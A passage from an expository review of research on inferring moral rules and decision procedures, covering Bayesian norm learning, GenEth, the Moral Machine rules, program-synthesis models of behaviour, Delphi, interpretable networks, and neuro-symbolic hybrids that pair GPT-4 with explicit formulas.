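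The broad rule about litter, like the ten-sided die, spreads its probability over more possible outcomes. Suppose that half of the violations of the broad rule are dropping litter and half are walking past it. If the adult's objections are a random sample of violations, each objection to dropping is twice as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one. After three such examples the evidence favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1, and after five by 32 to 1. The child can infer that walking past litter is allowed without being told, because under the broad rule some of the objections would probably have been to walking past it.

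The size principle applies when the rule itself determines which examples a learner sees, as when an adult points out violations. It did not apply to Omar, because the researcher chose the ten pairs independently of his procedure. Applying to fewer cases therefore did not make a program more likely, and she needed a length penalty to keep the candidates simple.

*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about research by Nichols and colleagues, describes how participants learned new rules from examples of violations and then judged new cases. When every example showed someone causing an outcome, participants extended the rule to similar acts but not to people who had failed to prevent the outcome. To teach them that the rule covered omissions, the experimenters had to include omissions among the examples.

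In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome. The size principle seems too weak to explain this alone, since one example in the litter case favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Participants probably expected the rule to be act-based from the start, which could reflect an innate bias. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people have learned an *overhypothesis*, a general belief about what rules are like, from the many act-based rules they already know. In Bayesian terms, people's prior for a new rule comes from the rules they learned earlier.

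They tested this by changing which rules people learned first. Participants who had learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing one than participants who had learned three act-based rules. Learning three rules against allowing an outcome had a larger effect than learning one. In a final study, participants read examples of laws that punish people even for accidents, and became more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents. These results show that experience can shift the expectation, but the expectation might still have begun as an innate bias that people can adjust.

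#### Whom a rule applies to

The size principle makes a more precise prediction about which people a rule covers, because experimenters can control the size of a group exactly. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were each labelled as breaking a rule. The rule might forbid ribbons for everyone or only for that group.

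If the rule applied to everyone on the island, all four violators would be unlikely to come from a group that made up 20 percent of the population, but could easily come from one that made up 80 percent. Accordingly, participants applied the rule to a ribbon-wearer from the other group 28 percent of the time when the violators came from a 20 percent minority, 39 percent when the groups were equal in size and 48 percent when the violators came from an 80 percent majority. This counts against the idea that people automatically assume a group's rules apply only to its members. Such a bias should have had the same effect in all three conditions, because only the sizes of the groups changed.

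However, the effect was much smaller than the size principle predicts. For a learner who starts with no preference between the rules, four violators from a 20 percent minority favour the narrow rule by $5^4$, or 625 to 1, leaving the broad rule with a probability below 1 percent. In the other two conditions, the broad rule's probability would be about 6 and 29 percent. Careless answers may explain part of the gap, since about a tenth of participants didn't apply the rule even to another ribbon-wearer from the group they had seen breaking it. Partington and colleagues also found people more inclusive than an unbiased Bayesian model, and think people may be biased towards inclusive rules. They repeated the experiment with 120 children. The 7- and 8-year-olds used the group sizes as the adults did, while the 5- and 6-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless of group size.

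#### What to do when no rule applies

A list of rules also needs a default for cases that none of them covers. The kidney language uses a coin toss, but people seem to infer a default from the kind of rules they are taught. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told 80 adults about a farm with four barns and only two rules for mice. Half read that mice must not visit the red or yellow barns, and rated a visit to the green barn 5.7 out of 6 for permissibility. The other half read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and rated the same visit 1.9.

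The rules don't logically settle whether mice may visit an unlisted barn. A learner can still infer that they may not by assuming that whoever wrote the rules was trying to be informative, because nobody would bother to list two permitted barns if mice could go anywhere. When 40 other participants read that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns, their ratings for the green barn averaged 4.0, not significantly different from the middle of the scale. Obligations evidently gave much less guidance about the default than permissions did. A program inferred from a few stated rules could therefore match all of them and still have the wrong default in its last line.

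#### Limits of learning from examples

Learning norms is harder when the learner only watches behaviour and nobody labels the violations. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes artificial agents that infer a society's norms by observing how others act. They learned many kinds of norm efficiently, even though the other agents complied with some of them, such as an obligation to clean a dirty river, only occasionally. But when others failed to meet a norm that was hard to satisfy, the learner often concluded that the norm did not exist. Allowing for error only partly helps, because it treats failures as random, while a demanding norm produces them repeatedly. A learner may also mistake something people merely happen not to do for something forbidden. The agents also learned overlapping rules, where one logically implied another. Penalising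 the length of the whole list would give a learner a reason to drop the redundant ones.

The size principle also doesn't explain where a moral learner's candidate rules come from. A child can compare "don't drop litter" with "don't leave litter" only if she already understands the difference between causing something and allowing it. Like the building blocks of a domain-specific language, these concepts must be in place before the learner can compare rules statistically. May adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning must explain broad rules as fully as narrow ones. He also doubts that people learn all their moral views from examples of what others call wrong. Many Americans came to accept gay people after a child, friend or colleague came out, apparently because they noticed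 an inconsistency between how they felt about that person and how they judged others.

*Learning social rules* raises a related objection. Narrow learning makes sense if rules are arbitrary, but people can also ask what a rule is for, then extend or change it to serve that purpose better. If the litter rule is meant to keep the streets clean, people have some reason to pick up what others have dropped, even if no adult has ever objected to leaving it. Similarly, it is hard to think of a purpose for voting that would justify giving the vote only to men. Neither the likelihood nor the length prior measures whether a rule serves its purpose, so a learner who relied on them alone would accept the exclusion of women as long as it fitted the examples.

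## What synthesized programs have explained so far

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have been learning rules from moral verdicts since at least 2006. They use experts' verdicts about which action is right because they want machines to follow explicit principles that ethicists agree on. The researcher who worked with Omar was instead studying how an individual decides.

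### Learning a principle from ethicists

Anderson and Anderson (2014) present GenEth, a program that works out a principle in dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a case with two possible actions, names the morally relevant features and decides which action is better. GenEth turns each feature into a duty, such as preventing harm, and records how far each action satisfies or violates it as a positive or negative whole number.

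In one set of cases, a car's computer has to decide whether to take control from the driver. The duties are to avoid collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver is going far too fast for no apparent reason. Taking control scores 2 for the speed limit and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver in control scores −2 and 1. The ethicist prefers taking control. GenEth subtracts the second set of scores from the first and records that the preferred action scores 4 points higher on the speed limit, 2 points lower on autonomy and the same on every other duty.

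A principle is a list of clauses, each of which sets minimums for these differences. One action is preferable to another if it meets every minimum in at least one clause. GenEth starts with a clause that favours every action over every other. It raises the minimums step by step until the clause no longer favours any action that the ethicist rejected. If the clause misses some actions the ethicist preferred, GenEth adds another clause and repeats the process until the list covers them all.

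From six driving cases, GenEth learned five clauses. One of them favours an action if

$$\Delta_{\text{speed limit}} \geq 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_{\text{harm}} \geq -1,$$

where $\Delta$ is the action's lead over the alternative in satisfying a duty. For the driver with no excuse, taking control is 4 points ahead on speed and level on preventing harm, so the clause favours it. In another case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. Taking control is still 2 points ahead on speed, but it is 2 points behind on preventing harm, so the clause doesn't favour it. A different clause, which requires only a lead of at least 1 on preventing harm, favours leaving the driver alone.

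Anderson and Anderson chose rules over weights partly because they had proved earlier that fixed weights can't capture every relationship between duties. But these six cases don't require rules. If preventing harm and staying in lane each have a weight of 2 and the other duties have a weight of 1, a weighted sum gives the ethicist's verdict in all six.

The weighted sum even does better on some new cases. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child, and the car would stay in lane and hit the child if it took control. Compared with leaving the driver in control, taking control scores 2 points higher on staying in lane and 2 points lower on both autonomy and preventing harm. Taking control satisfies a learned clause that requires only a lead of at least 1 on staying in lane, while leaving the driver in control satisfies the clause about preventing harm. The principle therefore ranks the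 two actions equally, whereas the weighted sum ranks leaving the driver in control higher. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle, and if an ethicist entered this one, GenEth would have to tighten the clause about staying in lane.

GenEth can also detect that its description of the cases is incomplete. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature that distinguishes the cases or a finer scale for an existing feature. This partly solves the problem of uncoded facts, such as the patients' ages in the kidney example, but GenEth can detect a missing feature only when two cases contradict each other in this way.

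To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent, and on each question a majority agreed with it. The project's own ethicist was one of the five and agreed every time, while the other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent. About 60 percent of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the original verdicts, but only the remaining questions test whether GenEth's principle extends to new cases.

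MedEthEx, an earlier system by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, needed even fewer examples. It handled a type of dilemma with three duties and 18 possible combinations of scores, and it needed only four training cases to learn a principle that covered all the others. It could learn from so few because an expert had already reduced each dilemma to three numbers, which is arguably the harder part of the judgment.

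### Learning a principle from the public

The Andersons hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) propose letting the public settle some of these disagreements. Experts choose the conflicting considerations and approve the cases, the public judges those cases, and inductive logic programming turns the majority's verdicts into rules. One version of the rules would guide machines, and another would state the policy in words. The experts' role is meant to protect minorities and keep out irrelevant considerations.

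Awad and colleagues demonstrated the method on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, using about 15,500 responses from about 1,200 people. In each dilemma, a car had to hit either one person or two people of the opposite sex. One side was crossing legally and the other illegally. Half the dilemmas involved only adults and the other half only children.

The majority spared the people crossing legally in all 16 dilemmas, so a single condition on legality would reproduce every verdict. The published principle has two clauses that also set conditions on sex and age. These extra conditions make no difference in the 16 dilemmas, but they could in others. For instance, the principle favours sparing one man crossing legally over five men crossing illegally, but gives no verdict if all six are women. The majority's verdicts do not support this distinction. A penalty on length, like the one in Omar's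 example, would have favoured the single condition.

Awad and colleagues also used a second algorithm to find a rule that would express the majority's policy more clearly. It starts with the strictest possible clause and loosens it only as far as the preferred actions require. The clause they print accepts either action in all eight dilemmas about adults, and in those about children it favours saving more children, whether or not they are crossing legally. Yet they interpret it as giving priority to people who cross legally. The printed calculation seems to use verdicts from an invented policy, an illustration from earlier in the paper. With the majority's verdicts, the same algorithm would require a lead of at least 3 on legality, which does express their policy.

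This error is easy to correct and doesn't count against the general proposal, but it shows that a readable rule still needs checking against the cases, because people can take a clause to mean what they expect it to mean. A more basic limitation is that the method learns only from the majority's answer to each dilemma, so a 51 to 49 split counts the same as a 95 to 5 split. As with any pooled model, the rule may also fit nobody in the sample. The respondents were mostly men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college, and Awad and colleagues recommend a nationally representative sample for real policies.

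### Predicting routines

More recent systems learn programs from people's actions rather than from moral judgments, but their developers tested them on tasks with no moral content. ROTE, by Jha and colleagues, scores Python programs that a language model proposes to explain someone's actions. As more actions come in, it can also replace improbable programs with new ones, which improved its early predictions when it had only a few candidate programs.

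The first test environment was a grid in which agents walk around walls and carry coloured blocks. Ten agents followed hand-written programs for tasks such as patrolling the grid or looking for all the green blocks. The second environment was a simulated home in which an agent does chores, such as finding a plate and cleaning it. ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools the agent would use next.

Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with a neural network trained to imitate the agents, a system that infers their goals and beliefs, and a language model that predicts the next action directly. ROTE was more accurate than all three in both environments, by as much as 50 percent. It also predicted actions better after the agents moved to a new grid, using programs it had inferred in the old one. This is useful because a model that has captured someone's procedure should still work when the surroundings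 change.

In the human study, ten people acted out each of the ten hand-written behaviours from a description, without seeing the code. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of someone's behaviour and predicted the next five. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as these predictors. It did better on some repetitive patterns, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but much worse on behaviour with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

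These tests favoured ROTE in one respect, because the scripted agents were short programs and the human participants were following instructions based on the same programs. A method that looks for short programs should do well in such a test, whether or not people usually behave this way. The household results are less open to this objection because language models controlled those agents. ROTE still beat its rivals there, but its accuracy fell when Jha and colleagues forced its programs into the simple form of the grid scripts. With the human participants, ROTE did best when its programs had a clearly defined structure but some freedom in how to fill it in.

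### Programs for wrong answers

A person's mistakes can reveal more about their procedure than their successes do, because many procedures lead to the right answer. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* to study abstract puzzles, which again involve no moral judgment. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

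The researchers start with a program that solves the puzzle correctly. They show it to a language model along with someone's wrong answer, and ask the model to change a few lines so that the program produces that answer. They then run each edited program and keep those that do. For example, one puzzle requires colouring the least common shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer matches a program that picks the rightmost shape instead, which works for the first two examples but not for the third.

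The method found at least one program for 49 percent of the 7,402 wrong answers studied, which excluded blank answers, copies of grids on the screen and answers that looked like mouse slips. For comparison, the researchers tested every possible one-line change to the correct programs for about half the puzzles. These changes, more than 16 million in all, explained 26 percent of the wrong answers to those puzzles, while the language model's suggestions explained 52 percent.

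The programs for wrong answers were also simpler than the correct ones, partly because the method can replace lines but not add them, and deletes any line that no longer affects the result. LeGris and colleagues measured this bias by running the same procedure with the correct answer as the target. For puzzles with correct solutions written by people, the resulting programs were 5 percent shorter than the originals, while those for wrong answers were 19 percent shorter. For puzzles with solutions written by a language model, the figures were 3 and 24 percent. People therefore seem to simplify the rules, since the method alone shortened the programs much less.

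LeGris and colleagues suggest that people settle for a rule that is good enough rather than search for one that explains all the examples. Language models showed a similar pattern. When GPT-OSS-120B used less reasoning effort, its wrong answers matched simpler programs. This resembles the proposal that people use simpler moral procedures when complex ones take too much effort. In both cases, though, a simpler answer is only indirect evidence about effort.

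For about 77 percent of the wrong answers that the method could explain, the programs reproduced none of the worked examples the person had seen. It would be odd for someone to infer a rule from examples it doesn't fit. Some people may have found a better rule and applied it wrongly. In that case, the program matches their answer but not the rule they had in mind.

Several programs can also explain the same answer, with a median of two per wrong answer. To test how often the method identifies the right one, LeGris and colleagues created 148 wrong answers by changing correct programs in known ways. When they allowed up to three changed lines, the method found at least one program that reproduced the answer in 147 of the 148 cases, but it recovered the exact program behind the answer only about two-thirds of the time.

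### Searching for psychological models

ROTE and the puzzle study search for programs that explain particular actions or answers. Other researchers look for a general model of a mental process, such as learning or memory, that applies to many people, with a few numbers adjusted for each person. *Discovering symbolic cognitive models from human and animal behavior* (Castro and others, 2025) describes CogFunSearch, which finds such models by evolutionary search. A language model repeatedly alters existing programs, and the search keeps those that make the observed behaviour most probable. The behaviour came from experiments on people and animals that did not involve moral choice.

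In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) argue that searching for a good fit is not enough. Their system, DisCo, also evolves programs but adds two safeguards. A Validator rejects implausible programs, such as ones that look up the choice they are supposed to predict, use information from later in the experiment or give different results for the same inputs. A Cleaner looks for redundant numbers, has the language model simplify the program and keeps the simpler version if it fits about as well.

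Maya's weighted sum shows why redundant numbers are a problem. Suppose a model multiplied the difference between the patients' scores by a separate number for how consistently she chooses. Doubling all her weights and halving the consistency number would leave every prediction unchanged. A researcher therefore could not determine the size of the weights or the consistency number from her choices, and would be mistaken to interpret them as facts about Maya.

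Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on existing data from three tasks without moral content. In one, 548 people made two-stage choices to win money. In another, 386 people had to learn which of three options paid best while the best option kept changing. In the third, 1,358 people tried to recognise words they had seen before. The researchers scored the models on how closely they fit the data, with a penalty for each adjustable number, and lower scores were better. On people whose data the search hadn't used, DisCo's models had better average scores than the standard models in all three tasks. On the two-stage task, the best standard model scored 255, and DisCo's models averaged about 221 when the search started from a standard model.

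When the search on the two-stage task ran without either safeguard and started from the simpler standard model, about 18 percent of the programs it accepted gave different results for the same inputs, and 2.5 percent used the choice they were meant to predict. Its average score of 158 therefore can't be taken as a real improvement on 221. The scores also varied widely between runs. In another comparison, DisCo produced a valid final model in all five runs on each task, while GeCCo, another system based on a language model, did so in three. DisCo had an advantage because it had already filtered its programs by many of the same tests.

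The search can also produce new explanations. In the standard model of the task with changing options, people learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. DisCo found a model with one learning rate in which people gradually forget the value of options they haven't chosen recently. If this model is right, the longer people have ignored an option, the slower they should be to switch to it when it becomes the best one. Researchers could test this prediction in a new experiment, and confirming it would be better evidence for the model than its score.

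Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the parameters in their models correlated with traits measured outside the task. On the two-stage task, a parameter for how much someone plans ahead tended to be lower in older people and higher in people with higher IQ scores. The correlations were weak, around 0.1 to 0.2 in magnitude, but they appeared in repeated searches. Researchers could check a moral model in a similar way by testing whether people whose programs put waiting time first also express more concern for fairness on a questionnaire.

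### A project on individual moral programs

The John Templeton Foundation, a research funder, describes a project that would collect the data for such a check. The project's researchers want to learn *algorithmic moral grammars*, their term for models of both what people's moral reasoning has in common and how it differs between individuals.

Participants record guided audio journals, complete questionnaires about their values and decide what to do in hundreds of complex dilemmas written as realistic stories. The researchers label the features of each story that would distinguish one moral procedure from another. They plan to use Bayesian program learning to find a model for each person that predicts their choices and shows how they reach them. They also intend to fit similar models to language models' choices, identify where these differ from the models of people and use the differences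 to guide training.

The foundation's description gives the project's aims but no results. The design is promising because it combines moral cases, many decisions per person and a separate source of information about values. The questionnaires would test the models best if the researchers kept some of the answers out of the fitting. If they use all of a person's answers to build that person's model, a match between the two would show little.

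### What would have to carry over to moral choice

In this section, only the studies by the Andersons and by Awad and colleagues report results using moral verdicts. GenEth learns what ethicists endorse, and the Moral Machine demonstration learns what a majority prefers. Neither fits programs to one person's moral choices and then tests them on choices not used in the search. So far, the systems that model individual behaviour have been applied to block-moving, chores, puzzles, games and memory tests.

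One difference is that a single response reveals more in a grid puzzle than in a moral choice. A three-by-three grid can be filled with ten colours in a billion ways, so a program that reproduces someone's exact wrong answer has matched something quite specific, even though the language model saw the answer beforehand. A choice between two kidney patients has only two possible outcomes, so a match is much weaker evidence. Researchers therefore need many choices from each person and must select the pairs of patients carefully.

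Each choice a person makes can at best eliminate half of the remaining programs. The invented kidney language had about $10^{15}$ programs with five clauses, so finding one of them would take at least 50 choices. If the person slips on one choice in ten, each choice carries only about half as much information, and the minimum rises to about 94. Participants in the studies by Cousins and colleagues each gave more than 300 usable responses, so collecting that many choices is feasible. In practice, most pairs eliminate far fewer than half of the programs, and some programs make the same choice on every possible pair.

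The puzzle method also needs a correct program to edit, but people don't agree on a correct procedure for most moral dilemmas. Researchers could start from a common procedure, such as Ruth's priority order, and look for edits that reproduce a person's choices. The programs they found would tend to resemble Ruth's. They could measure this bias by repeating the search from other starting points, such as Daniel's counting rule and Maya's weighted sum, and checking whether the results agree.

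ROTE's results suggest that programs may work better for some parts of morality than for others. People wait in line, take turns and return borrowed things with little thought, and these routines are much like the patterns on which ROTE matched or beat human predictors. Decisions about who should get a kidney may be more like the goal-directed tasks, on which people still predicted better than ROTE. Features are also harder to define in moral cases. ROTE's programs read the positions of walls and blocks directly, but someone must first decide whether, for instance, a patient's drinking counts as a medical risk or as a reason for blame.

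A program would also have to improve on simpler models. A weighted sum already predicted about 90 percent of the choices between kidney patients that Cousins and colleagues held out for testing, and because people are inconsistent, there may not be much left to explain. A program's advantages would be easier to see where its predictions differ from the weighted sum's. For someone like Priya, researchers could fit both models to pairs of patients with many years to gain, where dependents determine the choice, and to pairs with few, where waiting time does. They could then test both models on pairs in between, and on a different scarce treatment that requires the same judgment.

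## End-to-end learned policies and hybrid models compared

All the formulas and programs described so far need someone to turn the case into features first. GenEth can't compare two actions until an ethicist has scored both on every duty. An *end-to-end learned policy* takes a description of a case and returns a verdict, with no stated procedure in between.

To make one, researchers collect descriptions of situations together with people's judgments of them, and train a neural network to give the same judgments. If $s_n$ is the $n$th description and $j_n$ is the judgment that goes with it, training adjusts the network to make

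$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

as large as possible, where $p(j_n \mid s_n)$ is the probability that the network gives to that judgment. Anyone can then enter a new situation and read off the most probable answer. A cheaper method is to prompt a general-purpose language model, which means describing the case and asking for a verdict without any further training.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that this kind of training is inherently limited, because even a network that generalises well can only be expected to predict how the people who supplied the judgments would answer a poll. If 70 percent of them would call leaving a wedding early rude, the ideal network gives "rude" a probability of 0.7. Like any pooled model, it may not describe any individual among them, and its prediction doesn't settle whether leaving early is actually rude.

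### Delphi

The best-known policy of this kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. They drew the judgments from four existing datasets and reworded them as questions and answers. They started from an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions, because moral judgments often depend on knowing how the world works. For example, seeing why it is wrong to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing that electricity is dangerous.

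Delphi's answers change with the details of a case, even though nobody wrote rules for those details. For example, it predicts that people will call killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

On judgments held out from training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4 prompted without examples. The older GPT-3 matched them 60.2 percent of the time without examples and 82.8 percent with some in the prompt. Since examples helped GPT-3 this much, part of Delphi's lead probably comes from training on how these particular crowdworkers judge and phrase their answers. Much newer language models now exist, so the gap may have changed.

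A better test of Delphi on new cases used 259 situations that the researchers wrote themselves by adding details of varying complexity to simple actions. Whenever a detail made people's judgments more or less favourable, Delphi's prediction moved in the same direction. It also matched the size of the change 74.5 percent of the time.

### Where Delphi fails

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on Delphi, reports that the public sent the system over four million queries. Some of the answers were very strange. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the developers on Delphi's weakness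 with unlawful acts. Their example is that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query on which Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make. A person can weigh the jobs against the deaths, but Delphi has no separate step for doing so. Its high accuracy on everyday situations is weak evidence of how well it handles such queries, because the held-out test contained few of them.

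Other failures reflect whose judgments Delphi learned. It calls eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive. The researchers tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that some group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of them overall and with about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or social class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2 percent. Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as claims about how the world is, which would make them poor tests of moral judgment.

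To correct these errors, the researchers collected new judgments on queries that Delphi had got wrong in public use, and trained a new version, Delphi+. Its answers contradicted 0.7 percent of the original statements about rights, so the new examples removed roughly half the errors. Developers can make this kind of correction only indirectly, because they choose the examples but can't choose what the network learns from them.

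A second approach, DelphiHYBRID, adds explicit reasoning. It splits a situation into parts, rewords it and runs Delphi on each version. It also applies ten general moral rules, such as the rule against killing. Some of the resulting judgments conflict, so a solver searches for the set that violates the fewest logical constraints. In the paper's example, Delphi rates "shooting a bear to save your child" negatively but "defending your child by shooting a bear" neutrally. The two descriptions mean the same thing and should get the same verdict, so the system labels both neutral. A reader can see which judgments conflicted but not how Delphi produced each one.

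### Looking inside a small network

A small network's internal steps are easier to examine. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small network on choices from the Moral Machine. It has 104,000 parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Delphi. For each type of character in a dilemma, it receives the type, the number present and which side they are on, rather than text. It then compares the two sides in two layers.

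The network predicted 77.1 percent of choices in dilemmas it hadn't seen. A somewhat larger version reached 77.5 percent. The network's predictions could depend on which side came first, so the researchers averaged them for the two orders. This gives the network the property Cousins and colleagues called complementarity.

Goel and colleagues ran the network on 20,000 artificial dilemmas to find out which characters affected its choices. On average, including a pregnant woman on one side made the network 12 percentage points more likely to favour that side, while including a criminal made it 10 points less likely. The preference for law-abiding people over criminals was mostly associated with the network's first layer, and the preference for humans over animals with the second. These associations are correlations between the network's internal activity and its choices, so they don't show that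 either layer causes the preference.

They tested causation more directly by switching off neurons. They compared characters in pairs to estimate a weight for each one, then added up the weights on each side of every dilemma. The network's choices matched this weighted sum in 92.1 percent of dilemmas. They then identified 45 of the 256 neurons in one part of the second layer that seemed to represent the sum. Switching these off reduced the match to 90.8 percent, while switching off 45 randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The 45 neurons evidently contribute to the result, but the network can do most of the calculation without them.

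The network's 92.1 percent agreement with the weighted sum is arguably the more interesting finding. It suggests that the network mostly does something close to adding, although always choosing the more common side would have agreed with the weighted sum 77.7 percent of the time. To find out what people do besides adding, researchers could study the dilemmas where a network and a weighted sum disagree.

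### Using a network to improve a formula

Agrawal and colleagues used such disagreements to improve their weighted sum for the Moral Machine, in a method they call *scientific regret minimization*. A more obvious method, looking for dilemmas where the formula's predictions are furthest from people's answers, can mislead because many of the largest errors may be due to chance. If people in general are evenly split on a dilemma but only ten have answered it, the share choosing one side will typically differ from 50 percent by about 16 percentage points, so even a perfect formula will often look badly wrong.

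As Agrawal and colleagues explain, a learning algorithm with enough data can estimate people's true tendencies better than the raw answers do. It can use answers to thousands of similar dilemmas to predict the answers to one. Let $p$ be the true share of people who would choose one side, $\hat{p}$ the observed share, $m$ the formula's prediction and $g$ the network's. Then

$$\hat{p} - m = (p - m) + (\hat{p} - p), \qquad g - m = (p - m) + (g - p).$$

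Both differences contain $p - m$, the formula's real error. The first also contains the chance error in the answers, and the second contains the network's error. If the network's error is usually smaller, researchers who want to improve the formula should compare it with the network.

Using this method, Agrawal and colleagues found that an adult companion affects people's willingness to spare a girl crossing illegally, a pattern they call an "age of responsibility". Adding terms for this and other patterns found the same way made the formula as accurate as the network.

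The method only works where the network predicts better than the formula, and it can't reveal the influence of facts the network never receives. It may also lead researchers to copy the network's mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues' new experiment on the adult companion therefore matters, because it tested the pattern on people instead of relying on the network.

### A language model reads the case and a formula judges it

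Agrawal and colleagues no longer need the network once they have the improved formula, but someone still has to code the facts. A *hybrid model* keeps a neural network for this task and leaves the judgment to an explicit formula or program. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, tested three ways of doing this with GPT-4:

- GPT-4 chooses the relevant features and gives each a value, and the researchers fit a weighted sum to people's judgments.
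- Psychological theories supply the features, GPT-4 gives each a value, and the researchers again fit a weighted sum.
- Psychological theories supply both the features and the formula, and GPT-4 only gives the values.

They used 148 scenarios about breaking rules. Some involve cutting in line. Others concern a summer camp that bans jumping into the pool because the splashes could ruin children's art. In a third group, a stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for instance by breaking all the windows. The third method predicts the share of people who would find Hank's action acceptable by

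$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\text{offer} - \beta \times \text{cost})}},$$

where the cost is the price of undoing the damage, $\beta$ is how many times that cost the offer has to be before people are evenly split, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly opinion changes.

Suppose $\beta$ is 2, $\gamma$ is 0.002 and the offer is $1,000. If GPT-4 estimates that new windows would cost $300, the formula predicts that 69 percent of people will accept the action. If GPT-4 estimates $800, the prediction falls to 23 percent.

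The results below cover all 148 scenarios. The error is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares of people who accepted the action.

| Method | Majority verdict correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4's features, weighted sum | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Theories' features, weighted sum | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Theories' features and formulas | 84.1% | 0.11 |
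| People's own feature ratings with theories' formulas | 88.1% | 0.08 |

The hybrids predicted the majority's verdict no better than GPT-4 alone, but they predicted much more accurately how divided people were. If 60 percent of people accept an action and a model gives a 100 percent probability that it is acceptable, the model gets the verdict right but overestimates the share of people who accept it by 40 percentage points.

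This comparison favours the hybrids because the researchers fitted the weighted sums to people's judgments of these scenarios, while GPT-4 alone wasn't fitted to those judgments. The paper's main text also doesn't mention holding any scenarios back for testing. However, prompts that led GPT-4 through steps based on moral theories reduced its accuracy from 84 to 72 percent.

Kwon and colleagues found a larger difference in a second experiment, about whether someone may use a powerful new fishing hook. One person using it does little harm, but the fish would die out if too many people did. GPT-4 alone matched the majority's verdict only half the time, with an average error of 0.44. When GPT-4 only estimated the consequences and the judgment was calculated with a formula for universalization, every verdict matched the majority's and the error was 0.13. When the formula used people's own estimates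 instead of GPT-4's, the error fell to 0.06.

The formula predicted people's judgments better with people's own estimates than with GPT-4's, even though people's were less accurate. GPT-4's figures matched the researchers' calculations almost exactly, whereas people expected the harm to begin before the number of users reached the dangerous level. People also often overestimated the cost of repairing property. If GPT-4 correctly puts the cost of Hank's damage at $300 but people imagine $800, the formula will predict far too much approval when it uses GPT-4's figure. The accurate cost is therefore the wrong input for predicting people's judgments, but it may be the right one for applying their values to the true facts. A hybrid allows either choice because it keeps the facts separate from the judgment.

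### Learning which contexts matter

Theories like the one about Hank exist for very few kinds of moral case. COMETH, a system that *Morality is Contextual* introduced in December 2025, instead learns from people's judgments which details make the same action more or less acceptable. It learns from the judgments of 300 scenarios mentioned earlier, with 50 scenarios for each of six actions and about 17 answers per scenario.

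A language model first identifies the main action in each scenario. COMETH then groups scenarios with the same action into contexts according to how people judged them. To decide whether a scenario belongs in an existing context, it calculates

$$D = \sum_{r} P(r) \log \frac{P(r)}{C(r)},$$

where $P(r)$ is the share of people who gave answer $r$ to the scenario and $C(r)$ is the share for the context. If $D$ is below 0.12 for at least one context, the scenario joins the closest one. Otherwise it starts a new context.

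In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. About 18 percent of participants blamed him, 24 percent were neutral and 59 percent supported him. $D$ is about 0.06 for a context with corresponding shares of 8, 33 and 59 percent, so the scenario is assigned to that context.

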